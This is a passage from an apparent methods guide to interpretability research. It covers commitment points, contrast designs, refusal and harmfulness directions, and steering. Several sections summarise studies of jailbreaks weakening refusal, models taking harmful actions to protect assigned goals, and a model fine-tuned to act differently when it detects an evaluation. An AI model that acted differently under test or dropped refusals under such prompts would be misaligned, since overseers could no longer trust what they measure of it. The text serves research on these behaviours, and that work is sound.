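*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) runs a clean version of this test on diffusion language models, which fill in a whole passage over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The researchers reserve a space in the passage and, at a chosen step, fill it with evidence for the correct decision, evidence for a particular wrong one, or a matched message that contains no evidence. The runs being compared are identical until that step, so any later difference comes from the inserted message.

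An ordinary language model is harder to test because the reasoning it has already written is based on the old evidence and stays in its input. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, measured what happens when that reasoning conflicts with new evidence. They took questions with supporting passages and edited copies of the passages to point to a different answer. The model reasoned from one version of the passages, and the researchers swapped in the other version before it answered.

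The result depended heavily on how Li and colleagues asked for the answer. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, gpt-oss-20b followed the new evidence in 24.0 per cent of conflicts when it answered straight after its own stored reasoning. It followed the new evidence in 78.0 per cent when a separate request gave it the same reasoning as ordinary text, followed by the same evidence. Across all the models tested, 65.6 to 87.0 per cent of answers given straight after the stored reasoning repeated the outdated conclusion. In two of the three models they compared, Li and colleagues traced most of the gap between the two methods to the order of the inputs. Letting the model reason again also made its answer match the new evidence in most conflicts.

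A commitment point therefore depends on both the model and how it is allowed to continue. Reasoning that settles the answer when the model must respond immediately can still be revised if the model may keep thinking. To explain a behaviour, a researcher should run the swap under the conditions in which the behaviour occurs.

A simpler test that deletes the reasoning would have missed the difference between the two set-ups. When reasoning and evidence agreed, the stored reasoning added 4.7 percentage points to gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on HotpotQA in both, even though the model's answers followed the reasoning over the evidence far more in one.

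The swap can also make a copied answer look like one the model had already settled on. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each piece of stored reasoning already stated an answer. For two of the Qwen3 models, keeping only the last line of the reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping all of it. *The Last Word Often Wins* likewise found that a model given a finished chain of reasoning mostly reads off the answer written there. A model that repeats an outdated answer may therefore be copying it from the input rather than relying on a decision stored in its activations. Changing the evidence before the model has written any conclusion avoids most of this problem.

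### Settling within the layers

When the model answers without written reasoning, the researcher has to make the swap between layers by patching. In the study of "able" and "unable" described earlier, replacing the activations at the connective stopped changing the ending after the middle layers. When a swap no longer changes the answer, later positions have stopped drawing on those tokens, but they may still be using the information they already took. In the checked sum, the last token may already hold a copy of the digits without having compared them, so patching the original digits would make the verdict appear settled earlier than it was. To correct this, the researcher would have to change the copied digits at the last token without changing anything else there, which is much harder.

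Another method is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an intermediate layer to see which token they make most likely. With this method, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the answer's probability was close to chance in early layers, rose through the middle ones, and often increased sharply near the last. The logit lens detects an answer only once it takes a form that resembles output words, so it tends to detect answers late. An answer could be settled in the middle layers but not show up until much later.

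*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also removed the direction of the answer token from the activations. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55 per cent of cases for one 32-billion-parameter model, with the largest effect in late layers. Removing a feature that only carries an already chosen answer would have the same effect, so the result does not show when the model chose its answer.

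### Answers that are readable but not settled

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared probing a model with altering its reasoning on the same tasks. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of two-option question and used probes to read the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They then took 50 correct answers for each model and task and tested two changes to the reasoning, replacing it with an ellipsis and lightly editing it to imply the opposite answer without stating it.

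| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

The anachronism task shows most clearly that an answer can be readable before it is settled. The probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before any reasoning, and the models seldom needed the reasoning to reach it. Yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning later text can still change it.

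Probes and forced answers can also give conflicting results. On the sports task, the probe for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.956, but removing the reasoning changed 52 per cent of the answers. The probe may have detected something about the question that predicted where the reasoning would lead. On logical deduction, the probe for Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 0.690, yet removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers. The model could evidently reach its answers without the reasoning. It may have worked them out later, or it may already have had them in a form the probe could not read.

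Both tool-use and post-hoc studies went on to steer their models, to test whether the early signal influenced the answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues used the difference in means between pre-reasoning activations with and without a tool call. They added multiples of it to induce tool calls and subtracted them to suppress tool calls, using 100 test cases each way. These are the shares of decisions that changed at the greatest strength:

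| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool use. The researchers took the tool-use direction from activations before the reasoning, but they applied it while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote everything that followed, so the experiment cannot show that the early state fixed the decision.

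One comparison suggests that the steering worked partly through the written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, steering at the same strength changed 18 to 29 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions, compared with 26 to 62 per cent with it on. If the decision had been final before the reasoning began, one would not expect reasoning to make it easier to change, although the two modes may differ in other ways. The steered reasoning also often supported the new decision. For example, when asked to play a song with only a tool for setting the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't, but under steering it concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

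Cox and colleagues added their direction at every token after the prompt, and it changed answers more often than random directions of the same size. They needed this comparison because strong enough steering in any direction can reduce a model to guessing, which changes about half of the answers on two-option questions. They acknowledge that they also steered the final answer's tokens, so part of the effect may come from directly favouring one answer over the other. In some steered replies, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. This suggests that the answer bypassed the written reasoning, but steering the answer tokens would produce the same pattern. Stopping the steering before the final answer, or restricting it to the prompt, would help separate these explanations.

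The result was different for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along the probe's direction changed barely more answers than steering along a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason depend more on what they write than on their initial leaning.

### Activations read after the answer

A study can also deliberately read activations after the model has answered. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses "commitment" to mean a model's willingness to stand by an answer it has given. Gemma 4 31B answered a multiple-choice question and then, in response to a second prompt, either let a fictitious user see the answer or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran recorded the activations immediately after the answer, before the second prompt. A probe on these activations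 had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. At the last token of the question, before the model had answered, the scores were 0.68 and 0.53.

Most of the signal about whether the model would stand by its answer therefore appeared after the answer itself. Activations at that point come too late to explain why the model chose option B over option C, but they can still influence whether it later withdraws that choice. A researcher who contrasts confident with hesitant answers at this position may find features that affect the withdrawal but had no part in the choice.

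Kumaran also steered the model along a direction linked to the confidence it expressed, after removing the part of that direction shared with the probabilities the model had assigned to the options. Steering towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers. Kumaran intervened at the last token of the second prompt, where the model decides whether to withhold. The result shows that the direction can influence that decision, but not that the activations right after the answer had already determined it.

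### Where to read the activations

The estimates seldom agree on a single token, so a researcher usually ends up with a range. The safest place to look for causes is before the earliest plausible estimate, where fewer after-effects can have arisen. This will miss some causes, because later evidence may still change an answer that is already readable. Features that first arise inside the range are worth keeping as candidates if a later test establishes their order. Features that first arise after the range are probably after-effects.

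The search has to cover layers as well as tokens. When the model answers immediately, a late layer at the last token of the prompt may come after the answer is settled. Moving to an earlier token helps only if the relevant evidence has reached it. A model may also represent the evidence and its decision at different tokens, as studies of harmfulness and refusal have found.

Averages over many cases can hide differences in timing. Suppose the model settles on its verdict in the first quarter of its reasoning for half of the sums, and in the last quarter for the rest. A contrast recorded at the midpoint would mix after-effects from the first group with causes from the second. Estimating where the verdict is settled in each case, and recording a fixed number of tokens before that point, avoids this.

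The model may also settle on its answer at different times in the two groups being contrasted. If it detects obvious errors immediately but takes longer to reach a verdict when it misses an error, a position halfway through the reasoning comes after the verdict in the detected cases and before it in the missed ones. Features that reflect a finished decision will then differ strongly between the groups, even if they played no part in detecting the error. The reading position therefore has to come before the commitment point in both groups.

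## Choosing the examples and token positions to compare

Comparing examples at an early token position keeps some after-effects out of a contrast, but the choice of examples matters as much. A contrast shows whatever differs between the two groups, so the rule for sorting examples into groups determines which features can appear in the result.

### Grouping by input, by output or by both

A researcher can group cases by the model's input, such as true or false sums, or by its answer, such as "right" or "wrong". If the model makes few mistakes, both rules produce almost the same groups. The invented study of checked sums left out the model's mistakes, so the model had answered "right" for every true sum and "wrong" for every false sum in the study.

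A two-by-two design adds the model's mistakes: false sums that it called right and true sums that it called wrong. These are the off-diagonal cells. Let $E$ be 1 if the sum is false and 0 if it is true, and let $D$ be 1 if the verdict is "wrong" and 0 if it is "right". Suppose a latent's average activation in each cell is

$$\bar a(E, D) = \mu + \alpha E + \beta D$$

Here $\alpha$ is the change that goes with the evidence when the verdict stays the same, and $\beta$ is the change that goes with the verdict when the evidence stays the same. Comparing only the correct cases gives $\alpha + \beta$. Sorting all cases by input gives

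$$\alpha + \beta\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $p_1$ is the share of false sums that the model calls wrong and $p_0$ is the share of true sums that it calls wrong. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time on both, $p_1 - p_0$ is 0.8. A latent that depends only on the verdict then keeps 80 per cent of its difference even though the researcher never looked at the verdicts. The table assumes this accuracy and equal numbers of true and false sums.

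| Comparison | Latent that follows the evidence ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0$) | Latent that follows the verdict ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cases only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All cases, sorted by input | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| All cases, sorted by verdict | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Same verdict, different evidence | 2.0 | 0 |
| Same evidence, different verdict | 0 | 2.0 |

Only the last two comparisons separate the latents clearly, and both need the off-diagonal cells.

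In a real model, an upstream cause will usually differ in both of those comparisons. The "digits do not match" latent may respond weakly to errors that the model misses, so its average will be higher for detected errors than for missed ones. A trace such as "correcting someone" should differ only with the verdict. A parallel effect, such as the latent that marks the column containing the error, can show the same pattern as the mismatch latent, and only an intervention can tell them apart.

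The cells also record whether a sum is false, not whether the model detected the error. If the stated sum is 47 + 38 = 95 and the model also computes 95, it finds no mismatch, and both "digits do not match" and "say wrong" stay inactive. Such examples cannot separate recognition from decision. Among the false sums that the model called "right", the useful ones are those where it detected the mismatch.

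Off-diagonal cases are often scarce. With 500 detected errors and 10 missed ones, Cohen's $d$ for a latent with no real difference has a standard error of about 0.32. If activations were normally distributed, about 80 latents in a dictionary of 16,000 would have $|d|$ above 0.9 by chance. A researcher with so few missed errors should collect more or check the top latents on a second sample.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

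Holding the output fixed can create an association that does not exist in the full set of cases. Suppose that half of all requests to a model are harmful and, independently, half contain a violent word such as "kill". The model refuses any request that is harmful or contains a violent word. Among the refused requests, half of the harmful ones contain a violent word, but all of the harmless ones do, because the model refuses a harmless request only if it contains such a word.

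A researcher who compares harmful and harmless requests only among those the model refused will find that a latent for violent words is more active on the harmless ones. The researcher might then give the latent a label such as "safe request", although it is unrelated to harm across all requests. Selecting cases by a common effect makes its causes appear related, which statisticians call collider bias.

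The researcher can detect the problem by checking whether the association also holds before selecting examples by output. For known causes of refusal, the researcher can prevent it by using matched pairs. Suppose each harmful request is paired with a harmless one that contains the same violent word, and the researcher keeps only pairs in which both requests get the same output. The harmful and harmless groups then contain the same violent words, though they can still differ in unknown causes of refusal.

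### Sampling several answers to one prompt

Another way to hold the input fixed is to run one prompt many times. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same sum may get the verdict "wrong" in 60 runs and "right" in 40. Comparing the "wrong" runs with the "right" runs eliminates all differences in the input, including ones the researcher has not thought of.

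But using the same prompt for all 100 runs also removes every cause in the prompt from the comparison. The model's activations up to the last prompt token are the same in every run, apart from small numerical differences, and a random draw decides which token comes next. If that token is the verdict, any later difference between the runs is an after-effect of it.

Such after-effects can be very strong. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts between an assigned goal and avoiding harm. The model first gave a one-token answer, for the harmful action or for refusal, and then called a software tool to act on it. When the researchers inserted the answer token themselves, the model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after a harmful token and about 3 per cent after a refusal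 token. Comparing harmful with harmless actions would therefore turn up many features that result from the answer token, even when the researchers inserted it.

Repeated sampling is more informative when the model reasons before it answers. Two runs may diverge in the second sentence, where one starts to check the tens column, and reach different verdicts ten sentences later. Features that arise between the divergence and the commitment point may have helped cause the difference in verdicts. They may also be by-products of the runs' earlier differences in wording, so they still need testing.

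Repeated sampling can also improve a comparison between prompts. A researcher can compare sums that the model labels as wrong in most runs with sums it labels as wrong in few runs, rather than sorting sums by one random verdict each. For a one-token verdict, the model's output probabilities give the same information in a single run. The researcher can find causes in the prompt this way, but has to balance the inputs again.

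### Harmfulness and refusal at two token positions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues applied the two-by-two design to refusals. They studied whether versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it.

Chat models receive a user's words inside a template, whose closing tokens mark the end of the request and usually the start of the reply. Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the instruction itself and at the last of the closing tokens. Both positions can draw on the whole instruction. They chose to compare the two after finding that the models refused fewer harmful requests without the closing tokens:

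| Model | Refused with closing tokens | Refused without closing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The drop suggests that a model may form part of its refusal while it processes the closing tokens. But removing them also gives the model a format its chat training did not prepare it for, which could weaken refusals by itself.

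To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and of accepted harmless ones. They then scored other requests by how much closer their activations $h$ at layer $\ell$ were to the first average than to the second:

$$s^{\ell}(h) = \cos(h, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu^{\ell}_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from $-1$ to 1. Both averages come from cases where harm and refusal agree, meaning harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so a positive score could reflect either harm or refusal. The off-diagonal cases, where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, show which of the two the score reflects at a given position.

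At the last token of the instruction, the score followed harmfulness across the layers of all three models. Accepted harmful requests were on average closer to the refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones. At the last closing token, the score followed refusal, from early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only from later ones in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens and found that the score followed harmfulness for both accepted harmful and refused harmless requests in every model only at the last token of the instruction.

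These are averages, and individual scores varied. In Llama 2, many, but not all, accepted harmful requests scored on the harmful side at the last instruction token. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to accept harmful requests, also varied in their effects. Those that used persuasion sometimes moved the harmfulness score to the harmless side. Adversarial suffixes and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal score, and in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. A group of accepted harmful requests can therefore mix cases where the model failed to recognize the harm with cases where it recognized it but accepted the request anyway, and a single average over such a group doesn't accurately describe either kind.

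Pooling different harms can blur a contrast in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each risk category. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of other categories, while the corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. They also subtracted harmfulness directions from requests in this category and asked Qwen2 whether the requests could cause harm. The model answered "No" every time when they subtracted the category's own direction, 52 per cent of the time when they subtracted the average direction over all categories, and 32 per cent of the time when they subtracted the political campaigning direction.

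The four cells came largely from different datasets:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | AdvBench, JBB | AdvBench, JBB, Sorry-Bench |
| Harmless | XSTest | Alpaca, the rest of XSTest |

Zhao and colleagues needed Sorry-Bench for accepted harmful requests because the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JBB. XSTest consists of harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "strangle options" for profit. The groups of requests therefore differ in style and vocabulary as well as in harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues also selected the accepted harmful requests separately for each token position, according to what the model did with or without the closing tokens, so the readings at the two positions may not cover the same requests.

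One of their later experiments suggests a way around the dataset problem. They fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token barely changed. The same request can therefore go in the refused cell for the original model and the accepted cell for the fine-tuned one. However, the contrast then also includes everything else the training changed.

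### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues then steered the models with a harmfulness direction, computed as a difference in means at the last instruction token, and a refusal direction, computed the same way at the last closing token. Adding either direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse, in up to 94 per cent of cases for the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent for the refusal direction. These refusal rates don't distinguish a model that treats the request as harmful from one that merely produces a refusal.

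Those two explanations predict different answers in the reply-inversion task. The researchers added a question to each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A harmless request should get a "No", which resembles a refusal. If steering makes the model treat the request as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly", which resembles acceptance.

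In the inverted task, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction promoted refusal in ordinary requests and agreement in the inverted task, so it cannot simply promote a fixed set of output words. The refusal direction promoted refusal-like words in both.

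The comparison has a design flaw because Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the extra question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the closing ones. They applied the refusal direction more widely because it had almost no effect when they restricted it to the instruction.

That failed attempt is useful because it compares both directions at the instruction tokens, where one changed the model's judgment of harm and the other had very little effect. The opposite effects in the main experiment are harder to interpret because they could depend partly on where the steering took place. Adding the harmfulness direction at the question and closing tokens as well would test this.

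### What the last token contributes

The activation at the last token of an instruction encodes which token it is, as well as information about the whole request. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at that position for models from 75 separate pretraining runs, and measured how strongly each prompt's activation pointed along it. The identity of the last token explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation between prompts in 71 of the 75, and 3 to 5 per cent in the other 4.

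One possible reason is that 84 per cent of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones, most of which presumably ended in punctuation. A difference in means at that token would include this difference in endings. In most of these models, the direction meant to measure harmfulness may therefore have mainly measured punctuation.

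Chang and colleagues used models with 1 billion parameters rather than the three models that Zhao and colleagues studied, but both groups took harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The way requests end could also explain some of the off-diagonal results. Zhao and colleagues print two examples of refused harmless requests, and both end in a question mark, so such requests may have resembled the accepted harmless ones partly because of how they ended.

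However, endings do not easily explain the reply-inversion results, because a direction that carried only punctuation would be unlikely to change the answer to a question about harm. The direction may contain both a large component for the ending, which dominates the readings, and a smaller one for harmfulness, which accounts for the steering effect. This would fit both findings. A replication on the original models with identical endings would show how much of the clustering remains.

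According to *HARC* (2026), the separation between harmfulness and refusal directions also appears in five model families. Testing more models makes it less likely that the result depends on one model's training, but it does not guard against a confound in the prompts, which would affect every model that receives them.

A researcher can remove this confound by giving every instruction the same ending before running the model, or by subtracting from each reading the average for prompts with the same last token. Chang and colleagues used the subtraction as a diagnostic.

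A second problem is that directions taken at different tokens may differ because of position alone. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoided this by computing a refusal direction and a moral-judgment direction at the same token, just before the reply. Their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5. Activations at that token vary along few dimensions, so even unrelated directions can have a high cosine there. In a simulation of unrelated directions, 5 per cent of cosines exceeded 0.41, 0.51 and 0.42 respectively. The measured cosines are below these thresholds, so they show no detectable link between refusal and moral judgment at that token, though Reblitz-Richardson cautions that the margin for Qwen2.5 is thin and depends on how the activations are scaled.

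### Features that respond to particular words

Vocabulary can distort a contrast just as punctuation can. Ma and colleagues tested for this in the 100 "reasoning" latents that ranked highest in their contrast, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They drew 1,000 passages of 64 tokens from each of two reasoning datasets and from general web text.

For each latent, they found the tokens in the reasoning text that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the web text. In the simplest version, they put three of these tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it or used them to replace random words. In other versions, they inserted two- or three-word sequences, or words along with the context that usually preceded them. They then calculated Cohen's $d$ between the altered and original passages and classified the latent by the largest effect from any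 version. A significant effect of at least 0.2 counted as some sensitivity to words, and one of at least 0.8 as strong sensitivity.

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents in each combination were at least weakly sensitive. The results depended on the layer as well as the model:

| Model and layer | Strong | Medium | Weak | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 54 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
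| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |

The rows give the number of latents out of 100 for a dataset of mathematics problems.

Ma and colleagues then searched for counterexamples for the latents that passed the insertion test. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about what each latent detected. Gemini then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning so that it should not activate the latent. They tested 248 latents this way and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

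Under this strict standard, a genuine feature had to ignore phrases such as "therefore" outside reasoning and keep its activation under any paraphrase that preserved the logic. A latent that responds both to reasoning and to the word "therefore" would fail, even if it were useful to the model. Taking the largest effect across several kinds of insertion also makes more latents count as sensitive. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may involve many latents together, which no test of single latents would detect.

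Insertion shows what can activate a latent but doesn't show what the latent does. A latent for "Wait" might still help cause the model to recheck a step. In a small steering test, amplifying any of three top latents in Gemma-3-12B did not improve its accuracy on mathematics or science questions, and in several cases reduced it. This gives little support to the idea that those latents improve reasoning, although the steering may have been too strong.

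Differences in wording need extra care when the contrast includes the model's own reply. In the checked sum, the word "actually" may appear in most replies that reject a total and in few that accept one. A latent that responds to "actually" will then rank highly if the researcher averages activations over the reply. This latent is a lexical confound because it tracks a particular word, and it is also an after-effect because the verdict led the model to write that word. Reading activations only before the reply removes the latent from the comparison.

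### Recognising a test and acting on it

The distinction between recognition and action also matters in studies of evaluation awareness, where a model changes its behaviour because it detects a test. Contrasting test prompts with ordinary ones will mix features that detect a test with features that change behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a 2026 ICML paper, studied a model fine-tuned to act differently under evaluation. It split the model's evaluation direction into context probes for recognising the situation and behaviour probes for selecting the action. Steering with one of the context probes made the model behave more as it would in a test, without a proportional increase in how often it mentioned being tested. This supports the idea that recognition can influence behaviour without appearing in the text.

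The same paper tried nine ways of building the contrast on another model, Kimi-K2.5. Four came from published reports on Anthropic's Claude models, and only one of those, the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, worked on Kimi. Even that one changed the model's harmfulness as well as its awareness. So a contrast that isolates awareness in one model can fail or pick up something else in another.

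### A procedure for building a contrast

1. Name the token whose choice needs explaining, and decide whether the contrast is to find what the model recognised or what it decided.
2. Collect all prompts from one source, and where possible write them as matched pairs that differ only in the evidence. Give both members the same length, format and last token.
3. Run the model on every prompt before selecting any. Sort the results into four cells by evidence and answer, and record how many fall in each. If the off-diagonal cells are nearly empty, use harder prompts, not cases from another dataset.
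4. Read activations at the same kind of token in every case, before the earliest plausible commitment point in both groups.
5. Compare different evidence with the same answer, and different answers with the same evidence. Keep the two lists of latents separate, and check that the top associations also hold before selection by answer.
6. Repeat the comparison within groups of prompts that share a last token or a prominent word. For each top latent, insert its most activating words into unrelated text, and relabel the latent if the words alone activate it.
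7. Test the remaining latents on new prompts before treating them as candidates for an intervention.

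## Ranking features by estimated effect

A careful contrast can still leave a researcher with hundreds of latents, and testing each one thoroughly takes many runs of the model, so the researcher has to choose which to test first. One option is to start with the latents that differ most between the groups, which assumes that they also influence the answer most. Another is to estimate each latent's influence from the model's gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the activations.

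### Contrast size and steerability

If larger contrasts predicted larger effects, the behaviours with the most distinct activations should be the easiest to steer. Researchers have tested this across many behaviours, with conflicting results.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no meaningful relation between how well two groups of prompts were separated and how strongly the resulting vector steered the model. They built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impersonations of public figures. Each vector was the difference in mean activations at layer 15 between prompts that encouraged the behaviour and prompts that encouraged the opposite or a neutral reply. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly the steered replies showed the behaviour. The correlation between separation and average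 rating was −0.045, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of two-option questions. Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and divided the gap between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups, which gives Cohen's $d$ when the groups are of equal size. Datasets with a larger value showed a clear tendency to have larger shifts towards the intended answer and fewer questions on which steering backfired by moving the model away from that answer. Steering backfired on about a third of all test questions, and on between 3 and 50 per cent of those in individual datasets.

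Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

which is the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance within the groups. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability overall, and 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets or between layers.

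The three studies differ in what they measured on both sides of the comparison:

| Study | Measure of contrast | Measure of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Bas and Novak | Gap between the groups, not divided by spread | Average rating of written replies |
| Braun | Gap along the steering direction, divided by spread | Shift in the model's preference between two answer tokens |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Squared gap divided by variance | Change in that preference per unit of steering strength |

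A raw gap is a poor measure because it includes noise. Suppose two groups do not differ, and each of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 1. The averages of 10 examples from each group will lie about 29 units apart by chance, while averages of 100 examples will lie about 9 apart. Bas and Novak similarly found that the raw difference shrank as they added examples, but steering improved.

They also measured success differently from the others, using the average rating of the steered replies rather than the improvement over unsteered replies. A useless vector could therefore get a high rating if the model already shows the behaviour. It is unclear what they correlated with this average, because they describe the separation as an activation difference in one place and as a difference in trait ratings between the positive and negative examples in another. If they used the example ratings,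 their result is not evidence about activations.

The evidence for a relation is therefore stronger, but only for separation relative to spread and for multiple-choice answers. It gives little support for ranking latents by contrast size, because all three studies compared one behaviour with another. A researcher with a list of latents needs to compare candidates for the same behaviour.

Separation may also predict steering because a strong contrast lets researchers estimate a concept's direction accurately, whether or not the model uses that direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew a concept's true direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference in means recovered that direction. They caution that their results are correlational and that a third factor could produce both good separation and good steering.

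Successful steering also does not identify which direction the model itself uses. Braun trained vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet steered about equally well on average.

### Features close to the output

How well a direction steers depends heavily on how close it is to the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to measure this closeness as the share of prompts for which an intermediate layer already gave the correct next token. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts and five models, each concept's highest share in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering.

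A classifier's accuracy at separating the groups was a much worse guide. On Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. In a demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards the answer "Paris". This worked at layer 22 of 26, where the logit lens had begun to detect the answer, and failed at layer 13.

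Billa explains this by treating the model's final output step $C$ as approximately linear, so that adding a direction $d$ to an activation $h$ gives

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

Steering then works when $C(d)$ favours the target token. A direction that meets this condition already points towards an answer word, as "say wrong" does in the checked sum. On tasks of this kind, ranking directions by how well they steer would therefore favour features that carry the answer.

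However, the tasks all had one-token answers, and part of the correlation comes from concepts that neither appeared in the logit lens nor responded to steering. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. Steering can also work long before the output, as Billa found with a refusal direction in the middle layer of a small Llama model. When steering with a difference in means fails at a middle layer, that layer may still contain a cause along a different direction that later layers use.

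The output score that Arad and colleagues gave SAE latents, described earlier, also reflects closeness to the output. It uses the best-placed of the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours. For that token, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without amplification. Few latents had both a high output score and a high input score, so a label based on the text that activates a latent is a poor guide to how well that latent will steer the model.

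Without filtering by output score, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the list of words the latent promotes. Keeping only latents that scored at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Filtering also helped among late-layer latents alone, so the score doesn't only reflect which layer a latent is in. But this test is partly circular, because the score and the measure of success use the same list of words.

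AxBench, a steering benchmark with separate ratings for concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, gives a more independent check. Arad and colleagues report improvements of two to three times over the benchmark's published SAE results for Gemma-2-9B. Part of that gain came from rerunning the benchmark, since their own unfiltered latents also beat the published figures:

| Layer | Published SAE result | Rerun without filter | Rerun with best filter |
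|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The filter itself therefore improved scores by about 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. That is useful for someone who wants to make a model talk about hair, but such a filter may discard upstream causes.

### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

The output score measures what a latent can do on a neutral prompt. To explain a particular answer, a researcher needs to know what the latent did on the prompt that produced it. The researcher can ablate the latent on that prompt and measure how much less likely the answer becomes, but testing a dictionary of two million latents this way would take two million runs for every example.

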